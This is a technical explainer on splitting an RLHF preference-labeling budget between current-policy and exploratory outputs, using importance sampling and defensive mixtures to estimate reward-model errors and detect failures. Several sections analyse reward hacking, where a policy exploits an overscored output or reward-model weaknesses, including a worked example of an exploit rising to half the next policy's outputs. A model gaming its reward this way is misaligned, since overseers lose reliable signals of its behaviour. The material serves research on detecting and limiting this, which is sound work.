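# Splitting a preference-labeling budget between current-policy outputs and exploratory outputs

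## What a preference label measures and where the compared outputs come from

A preference label is a human judgment of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. Language model developers collect these labels to train a model toward what people want, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to check whether the training worked. People can read only a tiny part of what a model can write, so developers have to choose which outputs to have labeled. The outputs can come from the current model, an older version, a different model, the current model sampled with more randomness, or a procedure that searches for unusual outputs. Ordinary outputs from the current model show what it usually does, while the other sources can reveal what it does rarely or would start to do after further training.

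### The preference-training cycle

A language model gives a probability to every possible reply to a prompt and writes its reply by sampling one word or word fragment at a time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, treat the model as a conditional distribution over outputs given a prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, and π(y | x) is the probability of output y given prompt x under policy π. Two samples from one policy usually differ, so a person can compare them.

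To train a model on preferences, developers sample two outputs to a prompt and ask a person which is better. They use many such answers to fit a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it returns a single number. They then adjust the policy by reinforcement learning until its outputs score higher on the reward model, and can repeat the process with samples from the adjusted policy. They use a reward model because reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can supply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the method up to video games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

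During the adjustment developers normally penalize distance from the starting policy π₀. Their usual measure is the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

To compute the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, π₀, we find how many times likelier each of the new policy's outputs is under the new policy than under π₀, take the natural logarithm, and average over the new policy's outputs. The result is in nats, and is 0 for identical policies. If the new policy produced only outputs that had a combined probability of 1 in 22,000 under π₀, and kept their relative probabilities the same, the divergence would be about 10 nats. Liu and colleagues explain that the divergence is penalized because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough can exploit its weaknesses.

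### From labels to scores

The standard link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a reward r and makes the chance of preference depend on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward difference of 0 means that a person is equally likely to prefer either output. A difference of 1 means that a person prefers the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Adding 5 to every reward would change none of these predictions, so labels can determine only the differences between rewards.

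To fit the reward model, developers minimize the average of

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

over all labels, where y_w is the output that the person preferred and y_l the other one. If the reward model puts y_w ahead by 1, the label adds 0.31 to the sum; if it puts y_w behind by 1, the label adds 1.31. A reward model that gives every output the same score pays 0.69 each time. Real raters also slip on easy comparisons, which the formula makes almost impossible when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

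A label is thus a single noisy draw. If two people both choose as the formula predicts, they will agree 61% of the time when the true difference is 1 and 79% of the time when it is 2.

### Why labels are scarce

Estimates of the price of a labeled comparison vary a good deal. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of commissioning one human-labeled comparison at about $1.30 to $1.55, compared with one to two cents for a comparison that AI models both write and label. The human figure is rough because it divides an older project's crowdworker bill by the number of samples and covers only labor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large reward-modeling project, gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators on that project produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, so 10,000 labels would take such a team roughly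 a month.

Time per label depends mostly on what people have to read or watch. The 2017 raters watched video clips of one or two seconds and answered in 3 to 5 seconds. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took just under a minute on average to choose between two replies in a conversation, and about six minutes when they also talked through their reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used deliberately hard questions and long answers, the choice alone took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. At that pace, 10,000 labels take almost 1,200 hours.

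Harder material also calls for raters who can tell when an answer is wrong. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. They found that the workers often preferred responses with broken web addresses, even though these are one of the easiest falsehoods to catch.

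People often disagree about which output is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored them throughout. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues, who selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and not for agreement, measured about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. In the cost study by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers labeled the same 50 comparisons per task and agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. Under Bradley-Terry, two careful people would agree about 60% of the time on pairs whose scores differ by about one unit, so low agreement need not mean careless work. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing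 the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, write that people disagree because they judge by subjective criteria, weigh those criteria differently, and miss small differences.

Extra labels average out that sort of noise, but neither extra labels nor a different choice of outputs corrects errors that lean one way. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the errors do lean one way. When they removed the least consistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

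### Why the source of the outputs matters

A reward model is reliable, at best, on outputs like those people have labeled, and optimization moves the policy away from them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this is a problem even with unlimited labels. If all the labeled pairs come from the starting policy, training selects the reward model that best predicts human choices on that policy's outputs. Once the policy has changed, a different reward model would predict best on its new outputs, because no reward model of the available size and form matches human judgment everywhere. More labels on the old outputs would not fix this, but labels on the new outputs would. Because new labels are slow and expensive to collect, Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old ones toward outputs that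 the new policy favors.

The visible symptom is overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while human judgment of the outputs stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of summarization policies against one reward model, each more strongly than the last, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more of it, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

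Measuring the whole curve with human labels would have cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. It labeled pairs of outputs, the team fitted smaller reward models to those labels, and they could then optimize against a small model and look up the gold score at every stage. One of their two ways of optimizing was best-of-n sampling: draw n outputs and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. It moves the policy by log n − (n − 1)/n nats, so that even 60,000 draws go only about 10 nats. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

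R = d (a − b d)

where the constants a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues put the downturn mainly down to outputs unlike the labeled ones. If longer answers are better throughout the labeled data, for example, a reward model can go on rewarding length past the point where it helps.

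A larger batch of labels helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model set-up with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL budget, whichever is smaller. When labels are the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 12%. All their outputs came from one fixed policy, and their theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing yet about the rewards. The result therefore describes the return on one large batch. It doesn't show how much better a second batch does when the first has guided the choice of outputs.

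### From one batch to deliberate exploration

The simplest plan is to label one batch of outputs from the starting model and stop. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared this with collecting labels throughout training. In the video game Pong, training only on early labels sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy changes.

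Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting labels in large batches, with retraining in between, as part of an effort to improve their labelers' work. Their batches already mixed summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baseline systems and the people who wrote the original posts.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers new models roughly every week for about five weeks. Their helpfulness data consisted of 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, 52,000 from a version that used an early reward model to pick its best outputs, and 22,000 from the successive RLHF models. To separate the effect of source from that of quantity, they trained one policy on the 44,000 initial comparisons and another on a set of the same size with about 15,000 from each source. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that the source matters at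 a fixed budget, though the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved. The result doesn't support labeling only the newest model, because two thirds of the mixed set came from the other two sources. Bai and colleagues also kept several model versions in use at once, partly because they worried that RLHF makes a policy's outputs less varied.

Meta made weekly batches routine on a larger scale, gathering 1,418,091 comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023). Its researchers sampled each pair from two model variants at different temperatures to make the outputs more diverse. They warned that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless new labels come from the latest model. They still kept public comparisons of other models' outputs in the training data, because they had seen no harm from this data and hoped it would make the reward model harder to exploit. For *The Llama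 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected new labels in each of six rounds and trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

Sampling from the latest model is still passive, because people see only what the policy happens to write. If the best answer to a prompt has a very low probability, people may never label it, as Li, Oh and Li (2025) point out in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. Their method is one of several that deliberately seek out rarely sampled outputs, for instance by adding a reward bonus for outputs in neglected regions. A related idea, choosing the pairs on which the reward model is least certain, goes back to the 2017 experiments, where it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

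### The allocation question

Let π be the current policy and e the exploratory sampler, meaning any other distribution over outputs that developers choose in order to show what π rarely produces. If a share α of the labeled outputs comes from π and the rest from e, the labeled outputs as a whole follow the mixture

q(y | x) = α π(y | x) + (1 − α) e(y | x)

A budget of 10,000 labels covers 20,000 outputs. If a harmful behavior appears in one of every 100,000 outputs of π, then with α = 1 the expected number of cases in the sample is 0.2, and raters will most likely see none. With α = 0.8 and an exploratory sampler that produces the behavior once in 100 outputs, raters can expect to see about 40 cases. However, they see a fifth fewer outputs from π, and the behavior is about 200 times as common in the sample as in use. An analyst has to correct for this distortion with importance weights (the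 ratio of π to q for each output).

Labels determine only differences in reward. If people compare on-policy outputs only with one another, and exploratory outputs only with one another, no label directly measures which group is better, so some pairs should contain one output of each kind. The values of α and e that make a fixed number of labels most useful depend on what the labels are for.

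## Deciding what question the labels must answer

Developers may buy 10,000 labels to measure how often the reward model is wrong about the current policy's outputs (estimation), to fit a reward model that will stay accurate in the next round of training (training), or to find a failure nobody knows about (detection). Each purpose has its own formula for splitting the labels, and a split that suits one can be nearly useless for another.

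To simplify the formulas, suppose raters compare each sampled output with a standard reply to the same prompt. Each label then covers one sampled output instead of two.

### Estimation: how often the reward model is wrong now

Let m(x, y) be 1 if the reward model and the rater pick different winners, and 0 if they agree. Estimation asks for

average, over prompts x and outputs y drawn from π, of m(x, y)

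If all the labels are on-policy, the plain proportion of disagreements estimates how often the reward model disagrees with raters on the current policy's outputs. With 1,000 labels and a disagreement rate of 20%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. Some of that 20% is rater noise, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with some of the labels.

Once some labels come from the exploratory sampler, the plain proportion no longer estimates the error rate on π. If the reward model is wrong on 20% of outputs from π and 60% of outputs from e, a sample with α = 0.8 will show 28%. To recover the 20%, the analyst multiplies each m by the importance weight π/q. No weight can exceed 1/α, or 1.25 here, because q includes π scaled by α. For estimation, the on-policy labels are what statisticians call a defensive component, a part of the mixture that equals the target distribution and so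 limits the weights.

An estimate of the reward model's error rate can be accurate even if it misses rare errors completely, because a kind of output that appears once in 1,000 samples can change the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the standard error. That is acceptable if the question is how well the reward model judges today's outputs, but it makes the error rate a poor guide to what training will do. Accuracy on a public benchmark is an even less direct guide, because the benchmark's outputs need not resemble those of π. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models' accuracy on its test set was a good guide to their performance in best-of-n sampling, but concluded that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports each reward model's accuracy separately on outputs of the initial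 policy and on outputs from a public dataset.

### Training: where the next policy will put its probability

A reward model for training has to be right about the outputs that the policy will produce after the update. Writing π_next for that policy, developers want the reward model that minimizes

average, over prompts x and outputs y drawn from π_next, of the fitting loss on y

They cannot sample from π_next before they have trained it, but they can predict it. Suppose that training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is then

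π_next(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where r is the reward model's score and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any policy p, the quantity that training maximizes can be rewritten as

β log Z − β KL(p ‖ π_next)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is 0 only when p equals π_next. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman notes that control theorists derived it in the 2000s, before language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

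The formula uses the current policy π as the reference for the penalty. If developers keep the original model π₀ as the reference, π₀ replaces π on the right-hand side. If they reset the reference to the latest policy every round, the effects of the rounds compound. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with an unchanged reward and exact optimization, t rounds multiply the starting probabilities by exp(t·r/β), up to normalization.

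### An exploit with probability 0.001

Suppose one kind of output, an exploit, has probability 0.001 under π, and the reward model scores it 7β above all other outputs, which have equal scores. Since e⁷ is about 1,097, the exploit's weight before normalization is 0.001 × 1,097 = 1.097, against 0.999 for all other outputs combined. Its probability under the next policy is therefore 1.097 / 2.096, or about 52%.

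A score advantage of 7β can be a small error. Ackermann and colleagues trained with β = 0.05, so the advantage would be 0.35. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward model then predicts that a rater would choose the exploit over an ordinary output 59% of the time. The move also adds only 2.9 nats of KL divergence. A limit on the KL divergence does not prevent this sort of jump because, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*, it still allows probability ratios that grow exponentially with the limit.

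With 1,000 on-policy labels, raters see the exploit once on average, and 37% of the time they don't see it at all. Reweighting these labels to represent π_next gives each exploit a weight of 0.523 / 0.001, or about 523. The exploit's estimated share of the next policy's outputs is then 0 if the sample contains no exploits, 52% if it contains one and 105% if it contains two. The estimate is correct on average here, but any single sample of this size gives almost no information about the outputs that will soon be in the majority.

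If raters compare two sampled outputs, the outputs' weights multiply. A pair with one exploit and one ordinary output gets a weight of about 250, and a pair of exploits gets about 274,000. Ackermann and colleagues, who reweighted old labels this way, had to damp the weights heavily in their language model experiments. One of their two adjustments raised each weight to the power 0.001, which by itself turns 523 into 1.006. They also moved the KL reference to the latest policy, and in a comparison with one run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method, with reweighted reward models, reached 68.6% with two rounds of training and 71.7% with three. Reweighting seems to help somewhat, but it can't supply labels for outputs that nobody sampled.

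Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the damage. They show that the average reward error under the new policy is at most

√(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square reward error on the labeled distribution)

where 1 + χ² is the average squared importance weight. In the toy example 1 + χ² is 274, so errors can grow by a factor of 16.6. The exploit nearly attains this bound. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model is wrong by a full point on the exploit and exactly right elsewhere, its root-mean-square error is 0.03 under π, while its average error under the next policy is 0.52. Tang and colleagues conclude that labels closer to the new policy reduce the factor, though they derive no rule for how many to buy.

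### The defensive role changes hands

The on-policy labels keep the estimation weights small because the target of estimation is π. The target of training is π_next, so the on-policy labels no longer limit the weights, but labels from an exploratory sampler e close to π_next do. If e equals π_next, no training weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), for the same reason that no estimation weight can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.8, the limit is 5, and 1,000 labels contain about 105 exploits instead of one. The match doesn't have to be exact. If e gives every output at least half its probability under π_next, the limit is 10.

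Estimation loses little from this. The 800 on-policy labels on their own give a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 1.3.

The target depends on the reward model that the labels are about to correct. The formula gives the policy that would result if the scores stayed the same, so once new labels lower the exploit's score, the next policy will be different. Smaller steps make the target easier to follow. If the exploit's advantage is β and developers reset the reference every round, its share also reaches 52%, but only after seven rounds. After four rounds it is about 5%, so 1,000 ordinary on-policy labels would include around 50 examples of the exploit.

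### Which errors matter for training

The danger of an overscored output depends on its score and its rarity. To make up half of the next policy's outputs, an exploit with probability p under π needs a score advantage of β log((1 − p)/p), which is 6.9β for one output in 1,000 and 13.8β for one in a million. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used an automated search to find token sequences that a reward model scored highly. The best sequence it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model used as the base policy. Raising its probability to 1% would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and increased the average score by only 0.026, so a KL penalty would keep it out of the policy's outputs. Unless reward errors are heavy-tailed, training labels are better used on moderately rare outputs than on the strangest text a search can produce.

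Outputs that the reward model scores too low mostly do no harm. An output that scores 3β below the rest keeps only about a twentieth of its relative probability, so it hardly matters whether the gap is 3β or 5β. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) similarly show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that in policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, a wrong score below the policy's initial average usually does little damage unless the output is the best one. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even help, because a policy can otherwise get stuck producing it. However, if the reward model scores the best output too low, sampling from π_next will not reveal the mistake, because π_next hardly ever produces that output. This is a reason to keep some on-policy labels even when training is the only purpose.

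Shang and colleagues also give a reason to treat the 52% as an end point rather than a forecast. They prove that, for a simplified class of policies, wrong scores on sufficiently improbable outputs barely change training over a given time. This probability threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the result is less reassuring for long runs. Best-of-n sampling requires no training, so with n = 740 it returns the exploit 52% of the time from the start. For reinforcement learning, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common, which could eventually give better predictions than the idealized formula.

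*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing mean rewards on held-out prompts misses discrepancies among the highest-scoring outputs, which affect the policy more. But a reward can stay accurate while the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an AI judge supplied the reward for training a small model, and the experimenters checked all 25,600 of the policy's samples in each run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy had not learned to exploit it. Without an answer key, people would have had to judge those samples one by one.

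### Detection: finding one failure that nobody knows about

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars already separate detection from estimation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification, which looks for any one situation, however unlikely, that makes the system fail, from estimating the probability of failure. That probability is an average over the situations the system will meet.

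For preference labels, let F be the set of outputs that show some unknown failure, and let π(F) and e(F) be the probabilities that the two samplers produce one. The chance that n labels include at least one case is

1 − (1 − q(F))ⁿ, where q(F) = α π(F) + (1 − α) e(F)

This formula has no importance weight. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 outputs of π and once in 100 outputs of e, as before, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 300,000 on-policy labels or 300 exploratory ones. With 1,000 labels, the chance is 1% at α = 1 and 87% at α = 0.8. For detection alone, the best α is 0 whenever e(F) is larger than π(F).

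Detection can tolerate errors that would ruin an estimate. The analyst doesn't need to know how likely e was to produce a given output, so a person inventing trick prompts can serve as the exploratory sampler. A false alarm takes only a few more labels on the suspicious output to resolve. Repetition is a bigger problem, because 100 more cases of a known exploit don't help find new ones. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods often settle on one failure, such as the likeliest or the worst, and leave the others unexplored. If 1,000 exploratory outputs show no failure, e(F) is probably below 0.3%, but this puts no limit on π(F) unless the analyst knows how e relates to π.

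### Why one sample may have to serve all three

Developers who divided 10,000 labels equally among estimation, training and detection would have about 3,300 for each. If they instead draw all the labeled outputs from one mixture q and record π(y | x) and e(y | x) for each output, they can use every label for all three purposes, with weight π/q for estimation, weight π_next/q for training and no weight for detection. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) makes a similar case for sharing samples in engineering, where samples chosen to estimate the probability of failure also reveal individual failures and the most likely one among them.

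The purposes also depend on one another. When developers find a new failure, they learn where the reward model needs more labels. Correcting the reward model changes π_next, so they have to measure the error rate again.

However, sharing has limits. The best exploratory sampler for training stays close to π_next, so it mostly finds failures that the reward model scores highly. For detection, developers also need samples from elsewhere, including failures that get ordinary scores and that training will therefore leave in place at a low rate. A reward model also usually does better on the labels used to fit it than on new ones, so developers have to set aside a random part of the whole sample to measure its errors.

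## How sampling from a mixture limits the variance

To estimate how often the reward model fails on the current policy's outputs, an analyst can use exploratory labels as well as on-policy ones, provided that each label is weighted to correct for the change in sampling. This technique, importance sampling, dates back to calculations of nuclear shielding around 1950. It can cut the number of labels needed by a factor of a hundred or more. A badly chosen sampler can give the estimate a much higher variance than ordinary sampling would, but keeping a share of on-policy outputs in the mixture limits the increase.

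### The estimate and its variance

Let f(y) be 1 if output y shows the failure in question and 0 if it doesn't. The failure could be any disagreement between the reward model and the rater, or something narrower, such as the reward model preferring a reply that cites an invented source. The formulas below leave out the prompt x, because prompts come from the same distribution whichever sampler writes the reply. The failure rate under the current policy is

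μ = Σ π(y) f(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. If the analyst draws n outputs y₁, …, yₙ from q, the importance-sampling estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ f(yᵢ) π(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

On average each term equals Σ q(y) · f(y) π(y) / q(y). The two q's cancel and leave μ, so the estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every failure that π can produce. Its variance is σ_q²/n, where

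σ_q² = Σ (f(y) π(y) − μ q(y))² / q(y) = Σ f(y)² π(y)² / q(y) − μ²

When all the labels are on-policy, q is π and σ_q² is μ(1 − μ). For a rare failure, the standard error as a fraction of μ is then about 1/√(nμ), where nμ is the expected number of failures among the n labels. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/μ samples (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*, lecture slides), which is 100,000 labels for a failure rate of 0.001.

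The ideal sampler is q(y) = f(y) π(y) / μ, which makes every numerator in the first form of the variance 0, and so the variance is 0. This sampler produces only failures, in the same proportions as π produces them, and each label contributes exactly μ to the average. Nobody can build it without already knowing μ and which outputs fail, but *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which concerns very low error rates on nearly solved benchmarks, approaches it in rounds, each time moving the sampling toward the regions where failures have turned up.

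If f can be negative, for example because it is the difference between two reward models' errors on the same output, the best sampler is proportional to |f|π. No single sampler then gives zero variance, but *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) notes that a pair of samplers can, one for the positive part of f and one for the negative part.

Rater noise limits how far any sampler can reduce the variance. Suppose a rater reports a failure on output y with probability h(y). The average of f² is then h, the best sampler is proportional to π√h, and its variance is (Σ π√h)² − μ², which is 0 only when h is 0 or 1 for every output the policy can produce. If raters disagree with the reward model on 20% of every kind of output, this variance is 0.16, the same as with on-policy sampling. Exploration reduces the variance only when some outputs are more likely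 to fail than others.

### How a nearly ideal sampler can fail

The sampler's probability appears in the denominator of the variance, so outputs that it almost never produces can dominate the sum. Suppose that a failure can have any length, and that half of the failures under π are one token (a word or word fragment) long, a quarter are two tokens long, and so on. An exploratory sampler e produces only these failures and matches the ideal sampler exactly up to 20 tokens. Beyond that, its probability falls to a fifth with each extra token instead of a half. (The tiny remainder of its probability can go to outputs that don't fail.) The two samplers differ on only one failure in a million. But at length 20 + j, the term f²π²/e is

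μ² · 2⁻²⁰ · (5/4)ʲ

which grows by a quarter with every extra token. The sum is infinite, and so is the variance. Real language models have a maximum output length, which makes the variance finite without making it small. With a maximum of 200 tokens, σ_e² is still more than a trillion times μ².

In *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction*, Yu, Lu and Li (2018) measured the effect on a problem with a known answer. Their sampler's density closely matched the ideal one in the middle of a five-dimensional cube but fell to zero at the edges, where the ideal density was small but positive. They repeated each simulation 100,000 times. With ordinary sampling, taking sixteen times as many samples cuts the mean squared error to a sixteenth. In their simulations, increasing the sample size from 10,000 to 160,000 made the error nearly four times as large, because larger samples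 were more likely to include one of the outputs with enormous weights.

### Adding on-policy outputs

Statisticians usually prevent this by drawing some of the sample from the target itself. Then q is at least απ, so no weight can exceed 1/α, whatever e is. Hesterberg (1995) called this a defensive mixture in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*.

A limit on the weights leads directly to a limit on the variance. The sum Σ f²π²/q is the average of f² · π/q over outputs drawn from π. Since π/q is at most 1/α, the sum is at most 1/α times the average of f² under π, which is σ_π² + μ². Subtracting μ² gives Hesterberg's bound:

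σ_q² ≤ (1/α) · (σ_π² + (1 − α) μ²)

For a rare failure, μ² is negligible next to σ_π², so an even split has at most twice the variance of on-policy sampling and a standard error at most 41% larger. With α = 0.1, the variance can be up to ten times as large. These limits are relative to on-policy sampling alone, and the mixture can still be much worse than e when e is excellent.

This safety increases the variance when e is good. If e were the ideal sampler, the on-policy labels would be almost entirely wasted, and the variance could be as high as μ²α/(1 − α) instead of 0. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.1, that is a relative standard error of about 1%. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) studies samplers that are themselves learned from data and gives a bound with the same tradeoff. One term is proportional to the learned sampler's error divided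 by α, and the other is α/(1 − α), so a more accurate exploratory sampler needs a smaller defensive share.

Hesterberg usually set α between 0.1 and 0.5 and found that the exact value made little difference unless it was close to 0. Yu and colleagues disagree. In their example, mixing in the target made the error shrink with sample size again, but at 10,000 samples the mean squared error with α = 0.5 was about ten times as large as with α = 0.1. It was also more than twice as large as without mixing, although by 160,000 samples the estimate without mixing was 26 times worse. Their sampler was almost perfect except at its edges, which is when on-policy samples are least useful. They did better still by giving zero weight to any sample whose weight exceeded a threshold. That works if the discarded outputs contribute almost nothing to μ, which is risky to assume about rare failures because a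 failure that e undersamples gets a large weight.

### A rare failure and 1,000 labels

Suppose a failure has a rate of 0.001 under π and 0.2 under e, and that e makes every form of it 200 times as likely as π does. The mixture then produces the failure at a rate of

r = 0.001 α + 0.2 (1 − α)

and every failure gets the weight 0.001/r. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, which deals with rare events in language model outputs, split the variance into two parts:

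σ_q² / μ² = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r

The first part depends only on how many of the sampled outputs fail. In the second, χ² measures how far the sampler distorts the proportions of different failures. It is the average of (a/b − 1)² over the sampler's failures, where a is a failure's share of π's failures and b is its share of the sampler's failures. With a constant ratio of 200 there is no distortion, so χ² is 0 and the relative standard error with 1,000 labels is √((1 − r)/(1,000 r)).

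The table also includes a less convenient case, in which e still fails 20% of the time, but a tenth of π's failures are of a kind that e produces a hundredth as often as π does.

| On-policy share α | Expected failures in 1,000 outputs | Relative standard error, constant ratio | Relative standard error, a tenth of failures neglected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 9.5% | 45% |
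| 0.1 | 180 | 6.7% | 96% |
| 0 | 200 | 6.3% | 316% |

With a constant ratio, almost all the benefit comes from having some exploratory labels. Moving from α = 1 to α = 0.5 cuts the standard error by a factor of more than ten. Replacing the remaining on-policy labels with exploratory ones cuts it by only another third. On-policy sampling alone would need about 112,000 labels to match the 9.5% standard error that the even split reaches with 1,000.

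When e neglects a tenth of the failures, on-policy labels matter much more. At α = 0, each neglected failure that appears gets a weight of 100, compared with 0.0045 for the other failures. The even split lowers that weight to just under 2 and the standard error from 316% to 45%. The expected number of failures in the sample is the same in both columns, so the analyst can't tell from the count which column applies. Most batches will contain none of the neglected failures, so their estimates will be about 10% too low.

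The even split is the best of the four in the bad case and close to the best in the good case, which favors it when the analyst doesn't know how evenly e covers the failures. If earlier rounds have shown that e covers them well, a smaller on-policy share is a reasonable choice.

### Using what the analyst knows about the weights

Importance weights average exactly 1 over all of q, but in any particular sample their average will be somewhat higher or lower. As a result, if the analyst estimates the failure and success rates from the same sample, the two may not add up to 100%.

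Hesterberg showed how large the error can get in an example with 40 draws and a standard normal distribution. He estimated the 1% probability of exceeding 2.326 using a sampler centered on 2.326. The typical error was about 0.26 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for ordinary sampling. But when he used the same sampler to estimate the 99% probability of not exceeding 2.326, the typical error was over 200 percentage points. A defensive share of 0.1 reduced it to 24 points, and a share of 0.5 reduced it to about 8, still about five times the error of ordinary sampling.

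Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n makes the two estimates add up. Analysts have to do this anyway when they know a probability only up to a constant, as in the formula for the next policy, where Z(x) is usually unknown. With a defensive mixture, the variance of this ratio estimate is at most σ_π²/(nα) in large samples, but it can no longer approach zero. Owen explains that the best sampler for the ratio estimate produces the rare event only half the time and gives a σ² of about 4μ². With 1,000 labels, the relative standard error for a rare failure is therefore at least 6.3% with any sampler.

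Control variates keep the advantages of both methods. A control variate is a quantity with a known average, which the analyst subtracts from the estimate to remove some of its noise. Owen and Zhou proposed in 2000 to build the control variates from the samplers themselves. With two samplers, one is enough. The average of e(y)/q(y) over outputs drawn from q is Σ e(y), which is 1, so e/q − 1 averages 0. The estimate becomes

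μ̂_β = (1/n) Σ [ f(yᵢ) π(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) − β ( e(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) − 1 ) ]

and is correct on average for any fixed number β. If a sample happens to contain too many outputs that e favors, the average of e/q will be above 1, and β determines how much to correct for that.

Two particular values of β show why this helps. If β = μ, the difference between each term and μ simplifies to

( f(y) π(y) − μ e(y) ) / q(y)

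Its numerator is the one that appears in the variance of e used alone. Since q is at least (1 − α)e, the variance of the estimate is at most σ_e²/(n(1 − α)). If instead β = −μ(1 − α)/α, the numerator becomes f(y)π(y) − μπ(y), and since q is at least απ, the variance is at most σ_π²/(nα). The best β must do at least as well as either of these, so

Var(μ̂_β) ≤ the smaller of σ_π²/(nα) and σ_e²/(n(1 − α))

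*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) proves the general version for any number of samplers. If sampler j has variance σ_j² when used alone and gets a share α_j of the n draws, the variance with the best coefficients is at most the smallest σ_j²/(nα_j). The variance is therefore never higher than if the analyst kept only the draws from the best sampler, and the analyst doesn't need to know which sampler that is. Including a sampler with infinite variance does no harm beyond using up the labels assigned to it.

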